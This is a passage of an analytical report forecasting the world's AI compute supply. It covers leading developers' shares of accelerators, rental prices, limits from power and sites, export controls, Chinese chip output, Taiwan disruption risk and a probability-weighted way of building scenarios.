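|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. That total assumes that chips start operating three months after they are sold. With a lag of six months, only about 12 million were operating and the five had 51%, so the claim of "under half" depends on a short lag. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, which is some evidence for a short lag. But Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, which would make the lag longer than the installation time.

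OpenAI's figure is one of the best supported, because it starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of power the company disclosed. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI assumed that the GPUs OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, then divided the power by what each type of server draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of \$16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100e, almost the same as the estimate from power.

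The estimate for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts, a figure OpenAI had reason to understate. As a partial check, Amazon's data centres in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e that Amazon had installed for Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta are the hardest to estimate because Google and Meta also use accelerators to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of that went to its cloud business.

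The leading AI developers have been gaining share of the world's compute. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, and its compute grew 17-fold over the next two years. Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold in 2025. Dean had expected the leading developer to have about 9% of the world's compute around the end of 2025, close to OpenAI's 11%. He expected the leader's share to reach 20% by the end of 2027.

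That still looks plausible. In May, outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI took to mean another year of roughly fourfold growth in H100e. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e, or 14% of the 50 million that designers will have sold by then, up from 8% at the end of 2025.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the world

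A developer that grows faster than the world stock uses up its headroom, the part of the stock that other companies still have. Epoch AI illustrated this with two companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that together start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world stock grows threefold:

**share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ**

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After 5.6 years the two companies would need every AI chip in the world. Demand would reach that limit sooner if the world stock kept growing only 2.6-fold a year, as it did up to mid-2026, or if all five leading developers grew their compute fourfold a year.

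| Who grows fourfold a year | Starting share | World growth | Years until share doubles | Years until share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leaders | 20% | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Two leaders | 20% | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Five leaders | 38% | 3-fold | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Five leaders | 38% | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In the fastest case, counting from the end of 2025, the five leaders would reach 80% in the second half of 2027. That probably won't happen, because other companies hold much of the remaining compute under long contracts or need it for their own products. But leading developers can pay some of these companies for their compute. Anthropic increased its compute without any extra wafers from TSMC by agreeing in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to \$15 billion a year.

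The growth factor of a developer's compute is the growth factor of the world stock multiplied by that of the developer's share. A company with 10% of the stock can quadruple its compute in a year when the world stock doubles, by raising its share to 20%. A group with 80% can raise its share by at most a quarter, to 100%, and after that its compute can grow no faster than the world stock.

The leaders could then keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry did too. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so four times as much new capacity would cost about three times as much. If spending on AI chips and data centres were \$1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach \$3 trillion in 2028 and \$9 trillion in 2029, roughly 8% of world output. Epoch AI says only that spending would have to more than double each year, and thinks even that is feasible only if AI dramatically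 speeds up economic growth. Even with that money, the industry would need about three times as much silicon every year, while ASML plans to make only about 30% more EUV machines.

Compute would keep growing even if spending stayed level. In the worked forecast, the world adds about 84 million H100e in 2027. If buyers spent the same amount in 2028 and got 30% more compute for their money, they would add 109 million, and the stock would grow 1.8-fold that year and 1.6-fold in 2029. Training runs would still get larger, but at less than half the growth rate developers are used to.

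### Training, experiments and serving users

How a company divides its compute between training and other uses matters as much as its share of the world's stock. Using Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the company spent \$8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took at most 27% of this and free access at most 7%, leaving at least 66% for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, serving customers had taken up to 44%.

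By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI reduced research's share of its compute in 2025, splitting the total about evenly between research and serving. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training runs. If the same was true at the end of 2025, OpenAI's largest run used less than a quarter of its total compute, or fewer than 440,000 H100e. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation, that would allow at most 1.5 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations.

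Dean had guessed that training runs would take 40% of a leading developer's compute in 2025 and experiments only 5%. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since a large trial run could count as a training run or an experiment. Still, a forecaster who assigns 40% of a company's chips to its largest run will probably overestimate that run's compute.

When chips are scarce, a developer that moves them from research to customers can earn more now, but it has fewer chips for the model it needs to sell next year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost seven times what it spent on serving paying customers, and customers wanted more compute than it could supply. It still kept about two-thirds of its compute for research and internal use.

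In the third quarter, Anthropic rented more instead. It usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but unexpected demand led it to buy \$5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports \$567 million loss* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of a B200, a Blackwell GPU worth about 2.5 H100e, at \$9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, \$5 billion would rent about 600,000 H100e for three months, half as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

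*Anthropic swings to \$567m Q3 operating loss on \$5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the purchase to the company's loss that quarter. But the loss also included a \$2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about \$1.4 billion, so it could afford the extra compute. Its longer commitments are a bigger risk because they total about \$895 billion, nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments.

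Large developers' demand for GPUs has sharply raised rental prices for everyone else. In *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), SemiAnalysis reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from \$1.70 an hour in October 2025 to \$2.35 in March 2026, although old chips normally get cheaper. SemiAnalysis may not be a neutral source, since it also helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, but separate data from Ornn also show rents rising. By October 2026, H100 rents had risen 35% since January and H200 rents 160%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

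The largest developers sign contracts for four or five years and renew their old H100 clusters when the contracts end, so few of those chips return to the market. Smaller companies mostly rent for one to three years. By March, suppliers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In a shortage, some of the largest developers' growth comes from capacity that start-ups and other small users would otherwise have had, so the largest training run can keep growing faster than the world stock.

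The market became less uniform in November. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that SemiAnalysis found a 10% fall in contract prices for B300 and GB300 GPUs that month, the first monthly fall for many contracts. Musk replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and where network speed mattered little, while large, well-connected blocks were becoming much more expensive. SpaceX rents such blocks to Anthropic, so it benefits if buyers believe him. But he was also looking for GPUs to rent himself. He wanted to serve Grok, his company's chatbot, from rented machines so that the part of Colossus 2 not rented to customers could be used mainly for training.

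His plan makes technical sense. A developer can serve users from many small sites because one or a few racks can handle a request, but a large training run needs many chips with fast links between them. If Musk is right about prices, a forecast based on the average rental price would miss a shortage of the clusters that matter most for training.

### Electricity and sites as the rival limit

Chips can't run without a building, a grid connection and power. S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that the GPU servers that manufacturers expect to ship will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030. The true need could be much higher, because the worked forecast for 2027 includes about 7 million Rubin GPUs, which alone would draw 20 gigawatts at SemiAnalysis's rate of 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

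Local opposition is growing in the United States. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many are narrower than a ban. Some apply only to sites above 25 megawatts, and others pause approvals for a period such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have permits.

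The immediate effect is small. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expect 38 gigawatts to open by 2027. A statewide rule could have a much larger effect, and Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms* that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate halt to data-centre projects until the state regulates them more thoroughly.

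A cap of 25 megawatts per site would hurt training more than serving. At SemiAnalysis's rate, such a site could power about 8,750 Rubins, or 77,000 H100e. That is plenty for serving nearby users, but to use the 3.9 million H100e in the middle case for 2027, a developer would have to train one model across about 50 of these sites. OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because some of their gigawatt projects are late.

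A shortage of either chips or power can raise GPU rents, because either one reduces the number of working machines. Other signs are better for telling which is scarce.

| Sign | Chips are scarce | Power or sites are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| New accelerators | Start work within weeks | Wait in storage |
| Old accelerators | Owners keep them running | Owners replace them to free power |
| Sites with power | Wait for chips | Command rising rents |
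| Chip orders | Customers ask for earlier delivery | Customers postpone delivery |

The treatment of old chips helps show whether power or chip supply is the tighter limit. With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so a gigawatt supports about 690,000 H100e. A gigawatt of Rubins provides about 3.1 million. An owner who was short of power but could get new chips would therefore have a strong reason to replace H100s, at least where the building could cool the newer racks. But SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts, some until 2028.

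Together with the sold-out wafers and HBM, this suggests that chips were still the main limit on the world's total compute in 2026. But power and permits may already limit the largest American clusters, and National Law Review notes early signs that sites with approvals and power are gaining value. The main limit can therefore differ between a forecast of the world's total compute and a forecast of the largest training run.

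The balance between chip and power limits could also shift quickly. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that US regulators ordered six regional grid operators in June to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. New rules could speed up connections long before new fabs open. But if many states restricted construction, power could become the limit just as the fabs due in 2027 and 2028 start to relieve the chip shortage.

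### What slower compute growth would mean for AI progress

Many forecasts of AI capabilities assume that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year, as it did until at least early 2025. If it only doubled each year from the start of 2029, by the end of 2031 developers would have an eighth of the compute they would have had with fourfold growth. Capabilities would fall behind by less than that, because developers also find algorithms that get the same performance from less compute.

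A simple model multiplies the two growth rates. The table shows how long a thousandfold combined improvement would take if better algorithms normally triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year. The rates are illustrative.

| Growth in compute | Gain from algorithms | Combined growth per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 2.8 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 3.9 |
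| 2-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold | 5.0 |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 12-fold | 2.8 |

If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, slower compute growth delays the result by about a year. The delay is longer in the third row because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, and some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. A chip shortage could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth.

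In the last row, AI systems do so much of the research that algorithms improve twice as fast, which fully makes up for the missing chips. Use of AI in research is growing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. We can infer little from this about how much faster the researchers make discoveries. Growth at this rate also can't continue for long. If the agents used 1% of OpenAI's compute, six more doublings at constant efficiency would bring them to 64%.

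How far AI systems that do research can make up for a shortage of chips depends mainly on whether ideas or experiments limit progress. Dean expects experiments to become the main limit once AI can do most of the research work. In his forecast, a leading developer raises the share of its compute used for experiments from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027, while running the AI researchers takes only about 6%. With a fixed number of chips, that change would give experiments nearly six times as much compute. But a developer can make such a shift only once, and it would have to take the chips from training runs or paying customers.

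Efficiency gains can relieve some of that pressure. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 while preserving its profit margins. If compute per task fell by as much, the same chips could handle two-thirds more tasks, or Anthropic could serve the same demand and move 40% of those chips to research. But lower prices may increase demand enough to leave few chips for research.

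Slower growth in chip supply should affect forecasts for 2027 and 2028 least. In those years leading developers can still take a larger share of the stock and move chips between uses, so their largest runs could keep growing quickly even if world production grows more slowly than expected. By 2030 they may have little share left to gain. Forecasters looking that far ahead should let growth in training compute fall towards growth in world supply, and state how much of the slowdown they expect better algorithms and AI researchers to offset.

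## What could make a supply forecast fail: falling demand, trade controls and Taiwan

A forecast built from component capacity assumes that buyers want every accelerator the factories can make, that governments let suppliers ship them, and that production in Taiwan continues. Any of these conditions could change within months, while building a new fab takes years.

### How a shortage inflates orders

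Some memory customers have inflated their orders to get a larger share of supply. A supplier that receives orders for 150 chips a quarter may plan factories to match, even if its customers need only 100. When deliveries catch up, customers stop inflating their orders, and those with a stockpile order less than they need until they have used it up. Orders could then fall from 150 to 80 while customers still use 100.

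AI demand could fall a long way before production did. An analyst suggested in July that demand for TSMC's most advanced wafers was 30% to 50% above supply. If so, demand would have to fall by 23% to 33% before TSMC had idle lines. But if customers are ordering 20% more than they need, real demand is only 8% to 25% above supply, and a fall of 8% to 20% would leave lines idle.

Take-or-pay memory contracts and Nvidia's supply commitments would also delay the effect of weaker demand. If customers cancelled orders, Nvidia would probably cut accelerator prices before it let wafers and memory go to waste. The compute stock could therefore keep growing quickly for several quarters after demand weakened.

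### Buyers who depend on loans

Even the richest buyers now borrow heavily. Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Slide on Worries Rally Has Run Too Far* reported in July 2026 that Amazon wanted to raise at least \$25 billion from bonds as its AI spending grew. Amazon could also use profits from its other businesses, but companies that mainly rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave, have less income from other sources.

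Higher interest rates alone have a fairly small effect. Repaying \$10 billion over five years costs about \$2.5 billion a year at 8% interest and \$2.7 billion at 11%. Most of each payment repays the principal, because accelerators lose value quickly and lenders want to be repaid while the chips are still worth something.

A limit on how much companies can borrow would do more damage. With \$2 billion of its own money, a company can buy \$10 billion of equipment if lenders finance 80% of it. If they finance only 60%, it can buy only \$5 billion, even though its customers want as much computing power as before.

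### The fall in chip shares

In October 2026, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the United States, lost more than 12% in seven trading days. It was the index's fifth fall of at least 10% that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks’ On Track For 8-Day Slide Erasing $2 Trillion*. On 5 November the index fell another 12.3%, its worst day since March 2020. Three weeks later it was still about 24% below its 29 October level, according to AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop*. AI shares fell again on 4 December.

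Only some of the causes of the fall in chip shares concerned chip sales. Two chip designers, Qualcomm and Arm, had published disappointing results. Asianet Newsable's *This Semiconductor ETF Is Set For Its Worst Week* attributes much of the fall to the midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigns that often attacked data centres. Investors were also worried about interest rates, new tariffs and competition from Chinese memory makers.

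Equipment makers' stocks had some of the largest losses. Cingari reports in *Chip Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* that Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials had each fallen more than 55% since June, while Nvidia was 24% below its record. This would make sense if investors expected companies to keep buying accelerators for now but build fewer fabs later.

Orders suggested stronger demand. ASML still expected demand to exceed its output in 2027 and 2028, and Nvidia raised its growth forecast later in November, after the worst of the fall.

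C.C. Wei said in October that TSMC was planning prudently for 2027. But Exame (2026) reports that he was concerned about consumer markets, where expensive components and economic uncertainty were hurting sales. TSMC also said AI demand was far above supply, and raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from over 40% to about 44%.

The orders are better evidence of accelerator output in 2027 than the share prices are, because contracts already cover most of the components. The orders are much weaker evidence for 2029, since customers order too much in a shortage and chipmakers can still postpone their fabs.

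### How a slump would reach the fabs

TSMC has a lot of new capacity it could delay in a slump. It is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from the four or five it used to have under construction, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. A chipmaker cutting back would probably finish the buildings it had started but order fewer machines for them.

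If chipmakers cut their orders for EUV machines in mid-2027, the long lead times mean that the loss of compute would come mainly in 2029 and 2030, when demand might already have recovered. In the same way, memory manufacturers cut investment during the 2023 glut and then had too few fabs in 2026.

### If AI developers slow down on purpose

Developers might also buy fewer chips if they or governments decided that AI was advancing too fast. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reported growing calls in October for leading American developers to slow down. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers paced their spending.

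The effect on chip production depends on what the developers stop doing. Suppose the leading developers buy half of all new compute and use half of that for research and training. If they stopped expanding research and training but kept serving more users, demand for new accelerators would fall by a quarter. Demand at TSMC exceeds supply by about that much, so other buyers might take all the chips.

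A pause in training would immediately stop the largest training run from growing, while the world's compute stock might still grow as planned. A forecaster therefore needs to model a pause separately from a limit on chip purchases. A pause could also frighten investors, which would make it harder for the other buyers to borrow too.

### Current controls on chips and memory

Export controls mainly change who gets accelerators. As long as buyers elsewhere want more than Nvidia can make, a GPU it cannot sell in China goes to another customer. World compute falls only if the chip suits no other market, as with the H20, or sits in storage while its owner waits for a licence.

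American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 or H200 in 8-bit arithmetic:

**1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800**

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licences for exports to China if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the US normally refuses licences for the B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast. Exporters of the H200 must show that the sales won't delay American orders, and China can receive at most half as many H200s as American customers have received.

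In practice, few H200s are likely to reach China under these rules. Nvidia has stopped selling them there, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Chinese officials had privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, according to 聯合新聞網.

Since November 2026, the US has also restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers need a licence if a data centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, a tiny cluster by current standards. The rule can apply to chips already installed, and data centres that were serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is an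 American company.

A rule like this can take effect within days. Some data centres in Southeast Asia may be partly empty while their owners look for new tenants, but in a shortage the owners should find tenants fairly quickly.

The US restricted exports of HBM to China in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). American controls can cover foreign products made with American technology, so they apply to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron.

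### Controls on lithography machines and the MATCH Act

The Netherlands has never let ASML deliver an EUV machine to China. It blocked the first sale in 2019 and restricted the best DUV machines in 2023. It extended its licence rules to more DUV machines in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* (2025). However, American companies cannot maintain machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, while Dutch and Japanese companies still can, which ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls a major gap.

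The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would close much of that gap. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV machines, anywhere in China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* lists five companies that would face wider restrictions, including Huawei, the memory maker CXMT and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. An earlier version of the bill would have banned toolmakers from maintaining equipment at these companies' fabs, but Eastland reports that the current version would require American permission instead.

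In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. They also added the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips. None of the three was law yet.

The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, with a possible 90-day extension (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the act became law at the end of December 2026, the US could impose the rules itself from about the end of May 2027, or about the end of August with the extension.

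Supporters of a ban on DUV machines argue that the machines are the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) replies that Chinese fabs already have at least 340 of them and that a ban would speed up China's work on its own machines. It adds that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which carmakers use in large numbers.

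For a compute forecast, the largest direct effect would probably be on ordinary DRAM. If CXMT couldn't get the machines to expand beyond 420,000 wafers a month as planned, the world would have roughly 2% to 5% less DRAM capacity in 2028 than planned, and phone and car makers would compete harder for the rest. ASML would not make fewer EUV machines, because it sells none to China.

China's response could matter more. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) predicts that China will retaliate, perhaps by tightening limits on exports of critical raw materials. Such limits could disrupt fabs outside China within months, depending on which materials they covered and how much the fabs had in stock.

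### How many accelerators China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend accelerators in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will make about 23 million H100e. Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce, so China's total is about 1.1 million H100e, or 3% to 4% of world production.

HBM is probably the main limit. Only 240,000 of those 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Half use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

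DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has instead blamed a lack of advanced manufacturing capacity, according to 聯合新聞網. A rough calculation favours Epoch AI. Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and a wafer holds about 143 of them. Hindustan Times reports a yield of about 40% for advanced chips made with DUV machines, compared with the usual 80%:

**143 × 0.4 ÷ 2 ≈ 29 accelerators per wafer**

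**1,500,000 ÷ 29 ≈ 52,000 wafers**

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, so that year's accelerators would use less than one month of capacity. Liang could still be right about SMIC's newest process, which makes the Ascend 950 and has only part of that capacity. SMIC also needs capacity for phone processors.

Analysts who make different assumptions still arrive at a small share for Huawei.

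| Estimate | Assumption | Huawei's compute output compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2026 | 2 million chips | 4% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Under 4%, at most 6% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2027 | 4 million chips | 2% |
| Epoch AI, 2028 | Only Chinese HBM | About 1% |
| Epoch AI, 2028 | Ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11% |

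The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls its own production figures very aggressive. It forecasts that Huawei's share will fall even as the company's production doubles, because Nvidia's chips will improve faster. The research firm Bernstein puts China's AI compute in 2025 at 14% of America's, but that figure probably includes the Nvidia chips China imported.

By 2030 the range is much wider. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise advanced production from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000, three times TSMC's N3 capacity in mid-2026. SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors into a given area as N3, and its yield is about half as high. At that density and yield, 500,000 wafers would carry as many working transistors as 125,000 N3 wafers.

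China would also need enough HBM and DUV machines. Epoch AI calculates that, on optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be a large increase for China but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### How much production depends on Taiwan

Nearly all leading accelerators depend on factories in Taiwan. TSMC has about 90% of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre capacity and will make all its N3 wafers there until its second Arizona fab opens. Its CoWoS lines, which should package about 86% of high-end accelerators in 2027, are also in Taiwan. The packaging companies ASE and SPIL are based there too.

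An earthquake usually stops fabs for hours or days. A blockade could stop them for months, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and the fabs need regular deliveries of chemicals and spare parts. A war could destroy them, and rebuilding would take years.

Factories elsewhere could replace only a small part of the lost production by 2028.

| Alternative | Possible contribution in 2028 | Main limit |
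|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona | 5-nanometre family and N3 | The N3 fab will still be increasing output |
| TSMC in Japan | Up to 15,000 N3 wafers a month | Production starts only in 2028 |
| Samsung in South Korea and Texas | 4- and 2-nanometre wafers | Full lines, and designers must adapt their chips |
| Intel's EMIB packaging | Equivalent of 40,000–45,000 CoWoS wafers a month | Works only for packages designed for it |

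If the Arizona fab could make 20,000 N3 wafers a month, it and the Japanese fab could together make 420,000 a year at full output. That is about 14% of the 3.1 million N3 wafers TSMC might otherwise make in 2028, and neither fab is likely to run at full output for the whole year. Intel's packaging capacity would equal 15% to 20% of the packaging capacity TSMC is expected to have at the end of 2028.

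The disruption would also affect South Korea's memory fabs. SK Hynix buys the base dies for its HBM4 from TSMC, so it could finish few new stacks once its stock ran out. Samsung makes its own base dies, but there would be far fewer accelerators that needed its memory.

### New output and the installed stock

Most accelerators work in data centres outside Taiwan, and these would keep running if the island's factories stopped. In the worked forecast for 2027, the world starts the year with 50 million H100e, retires 2 million and receives 12 million that factories finished in late 2026. If Taiwan produced nothing from 1 January and other factories added very little:

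**50 − 2 + 12 = 60 million H100e at the end of 2027**

The stock would be 55% below the forecast of 132 million but still 20% larger than a year earlier. In the second year, deliveries of chips from before the stoppage would have ended, and the stock would slowly shrink as chips failed.

By contrast, if a government order or a power crisis shut down a tenth of the world's installed accelerators, users and training runs would lose 5 million H100e that day, but new production could replace them in less than a month at the rate forecast for 2027.

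The largest training run would shrink less than production. Under the earlier middle assumptions for the end of 2027, it would use 1.8 million H100e instead of 3.9 million. Leading developers could reduce the loss by renting chips from smaller companies or moving their own from serving to training.

Carmakers lack this protection because every new car needs a computer, although existing cars would keep theirs. Tesla could keep installing AI4, which Samsung makes, while carmakers that use Nvidia's Drive Thor would depend on the chips they had in stock.

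### Adding these risks to a forecast

A forecaster can describe a few possible futures, estimate the compute stock in each and weight the results by probability:

**expected stock = sum of (probability × stock in that scenario)**

The following example is illustrative, and its probabilities are not estimates. It starts with 132 million H100e at the end of 2027, assumes the world would normally add 109 million in 2028, and ignores chip retirements.

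| Scenario for 2028 | Probability | Added (million H100e) | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production as planned | 70% | 109 | 241 |
| AI demand falls by half | 15% | 76 | 208 |
| Trade retaliation cuts output by 10% | 12% | 98 | 230 |
| Taiwan's factories stop for the year | 3% | 32 | 164 |

The second row assumes that demand starts 40% above supply, so halving demand leaves buyers for 70% of planned production. In the last row, 24 million H100e come from accelerators finished in late 2027 and 8 million from factories outside Taiwan.

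The expected stock is 232 million H100e, only 4% below the forecast without breaks. The 18% chance that the stock will be below 210 million might therefore be more useful than the average to someone deciding how many data centres to build.

The scenarios in the table are mutually exclusive, but real crises can overlap. A conflict over Taiwan would almost certainly bring new trade controls and frighten lenders, so a forecaster may want a separate row for that combination. Risks also add up over time, so a 3% chance each year becomes about a 9% chance over three years.

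A one-year slump in demand can leave the stock of compute further and further below its normal path, even after demand recovers. Suppose additions would normally grow by 30% a year, to 142 million H100e in 2029 and 184 million in 2030. If weak demand cut additions to 76 million in 2028 and delayed the later growth by a year, the stock at the end of 2030 would be 459 million H100e instead of 567 million. The shortfall would grow from 14% at the end of 2028 to 19% at the end of 2030.
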